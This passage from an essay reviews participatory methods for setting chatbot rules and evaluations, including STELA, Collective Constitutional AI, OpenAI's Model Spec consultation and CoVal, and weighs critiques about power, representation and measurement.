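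Researchers at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to chatbots. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, each group made up entirely of women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. The work had four stages:

1. Experts on hate speech listed themes for each community, such as the suggestion that Latinos are in the country illegally. The researchers used a language model to generate conversations in which a chatbot made such remarks, and chose ambiguous ones.
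2. Participants rated how appropriate each conversation was, then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator.
3. The researchers turned the discussions into rules for a chatbot.
4. Experts on the communities reviewed the rules.

This method included people whom user ratings would leave out. In many of the invented conversations, a hostile user tried to get the chatbot to insult a group. A real user of that kind would have been pleased with the result, but members of the group were not. The method also let participants hear each other's reasons, which neither Polis nor OpenAI's survey did. It produced a set of rules, which the researchers compared with those of AI developers, but it did not produce a trained model.

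For *Samiksha*, community members helped build a healthcare test for chatbots. According to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), they worked with specialists in the field to decide what the test should cover and how to judge the answers. *CALMA* (2025) starts earlier, using discussion to find out which qualities a community would want to score, instead of asking people to score answers for helpfulness or harm. Its developers tried this with two populations.

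| Project | Degree of participation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Writing principles | An experimental model |
| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | Supplying ratings, with reasons | Changes to the Model Spec |
| CoVal | Supplying ratings and writing criteria | A score for comparing models |
| STELA | Discussing examples, from which researchers wrote principles | A set of rules |
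| Samiksha | Helping to write and apply criteria | A test for health chatbots |
| CALMA | Helping to choose the criteria | A list of qualities to judge |

None of these projects let participants decide what a developer must do. OpenAI's consultation probably came closest to affecting a product, because the company uses the Spec as a framework for training, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

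### Were the participants any closer to users?

The two large panels were more varied than the 40 contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers. But Anthropic's screening made its panel more like chatbot users and less like the people those users affect, such as a landlord who has never heard of generative AI but might receive a letter written by a chatbot.

Most participants had no more at stake in a particular answer than a paid rater does. They took part because somebody had recruited them, not because they needed help with a deposit, and OpenAI's participants judged requests from a hypothetical user. Anthropic's participants did know that their votes would help train a chatbot, which many raters don't. By Carson and Groves' reasoning, knowing this should have encouraged thoughtful answers, provided people also cared about the result and thought they could influence it. But a typical statement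 got about 140 votes, so each vote made little difference, and participants gave up nothing by agreeing that AI should be respectful.

Participants also had to judge before they could see what their choices would lead to. On Polis, they voted on principles without seeing how a model would behave under them. Huang and colleagues accept that examples would have helped, since people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's participants did see answers, but the company never showed them its final proposals to check that it had understood their views. For CoVal, 685 of them came back to rank new answers, but this tested only how well the criteria predicted their choices, not whether they approved of the changes to the Spec. Developers could fix this cheaply by showing participants answers from before and after training and asking whether the new ones are what they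 meant.

STELA's participants had a different stake. The conversations were invented, but they contained stereotypes about the participants' own communities, ones the participants had likely encountered before.

### Consultation without power

Critics of such projects had anticipated some of these weaknesses. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Rating answers is work, and so is solving a CAPTCHA, even though it is unpaid. In consultation, a company runs short projects to ask for people's views, which it can then ignore. Justice requires a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. In such a partnership, according to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), communities help decide whether a model should be built as well as how.

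By this standard, Anthropic's project and OpenAI's were both consultation, even though Anthropic's participants wrote principles. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make its decisions look fairer than they are. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case from the 1970s and 1980s, when large American companies adopted participatory design to make better office technology more cheaply. Customers got better products, but the people who helped design them gained little benefit and no power.

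Defenders can reply that better products are worth having. They can add that outsiders can check what the companies did with people's views, because Huang and colleagues published the votes and code behind their constitution and OpenAI released its dataset. By contrast, raters' choices for commercial models usually stay private. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a related argument for constitutions in general, that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices.

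The critics are still right about power. Participants have authority in Coyne's sense only if the company agrees in advance to accept their decision, and neither company did. There are reasons not to hand control to 1,000 strangers, who don't answer for the consequences. But a company could commit in advance to adopt every proposal that passes a stated threshold or publish its reason for refusing. OpenAI gave reasons for its refusals but set no threshold, so participants couldn't know how much support a proposal needed.

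### Who gets outvoted?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus softens this by requiring a statement to have support from both opinion groups. But the groups are based on how people vote, not on who would suffer under a rule. Suppose 5% of each group is disabled, and every disabled member rejects a statement that 90% of the other members support. Agreement in each group is then 85.5%, and the statement scores 0.73, just enough to be included. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough subjects to form their own group.

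Focus groups like STELA's avoid this by asking each community separately. They don't settle what to do when two communities want incompatible rules, and nine Latino participants can't speak for all Latinos in the United States. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the communities they studied are large and varied. Still, the purpose of a focus group is to find harms that others overlook, and a single participant can identify one. Measuring how many people object to something takes a much larger sample.

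Self-selection matters more for the large panels. Hitzig and colleagues note that people opted in to OpenAI's study, and those willing to rank chatbot answers may differ from those who aren't. Quotas for age or income don't correct for this. If those who decline include people who distrust AI, a consultation will tend to overstate approval of AI.

Cost is a weaker objection than it seems, at least for a large company. STELA paid its 44 participants $75 an hour, or $150 each, for a total of $6,600. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. The experts, moderators and researchers cost extra, and a lasting partnership also needs people to manage it, whom *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls participation brokers. Sloane and colleagues worry more that a company may consult one community early on, then sell the product in places where it has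 consulted nobody, because its business depends on growing without the extra cost of consultation.

Members of the public can also be wrong about facts. Even if most people thought painless blood in the urine was harmless, a chatbot shouldn't reassure the man who asked about it. Samiksha addresses this by involving specialists alongside the community, and *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining "public will" with expert knowledge. Involving experts doesn't by itself settle how much a gentle tone should count against accuracy, which Coyne's division of questions also left open.

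### A say for the raters

Raters could also help write the rules they follow, which at present are mostly written by other people. *Desired behaviors* traces the common standard of helpful, honest and harmless answers to researchers at Anthropic, who chose those words partly because they were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind adopted them with small changes.

Sloane and colleagues' proposals for workers concern consent, fair pay and support for people who moderate content. These would improve raters' conditions but give them no influence over instructions. The methods used in the public consultations could give them that influence. A company could let raters add criteria to a task, as CoVal's participants did, and then have their colleagues vote on the suggestions, as on Polis. Gonzalo, the platform worker who thought his client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful,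 could have proposed a rule about such phrases instead of being marked wrong. If the 1,400 raters at GlobalLogic in May 2025 had each spent 15 minutes a month on this at $16 an hour, the wages would have been $5,600 a month.

Raters would be good at spotting instructions that are unclear or don't fit real conversations. They know less about what users want, and they have interests of their own. Someone with five minutes for each task has good reason to vote for rules that are quick to apply, even if slower ones would produce better answers. No published experiment seems to have compared models trained under instructions that raters helped to write with models trained under instructions the company wrote alone.

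### What has been measured in the models

Collective Constitutional AI is the only one of these projects to directly compare trained models. Its clearest result is a reduction in bias. The test gives a model a situation with too little information and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype, so a constitution that calls for impartiality might well improve the score. But we can't tell whether it mattered that the principles came from the public, because Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by adding a few lines about impartiality and disability themselves. To find out, researchers would need to train models in the same way on several constitutions from the public and several from staff, then compare the results.

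Huang and colleagues also had people compare the models' answers, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The judges were American raters from the vendor Surge AI, who earned at least $15.50 an hour, rather than the 1,002 participants. The raters found the two models about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which means it won about 53% of comparisons. That difference was barely statistically significant. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but according to its text, higher is better.) The participants might have judged differently, especially on the qualities they had asked for.

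The researchers also did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. The model tended to agree when shown principles found only in the public's constitution, but a model can endorse a principle and still break it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows specific principles in it.

CoVal instead measured how well the criteria predict people's choices and how well existing models meet them. In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings, the scores put about 75% of answer pairs in the same order as the group did. They then scored five models from the GPT-5 family, and all five got well over half of the available points. An internal version that complies more often with harmful requests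 scored lowest. OpenAI had not trained these models on the criteria, so the scores measure how closely the models already matched the participants' views.
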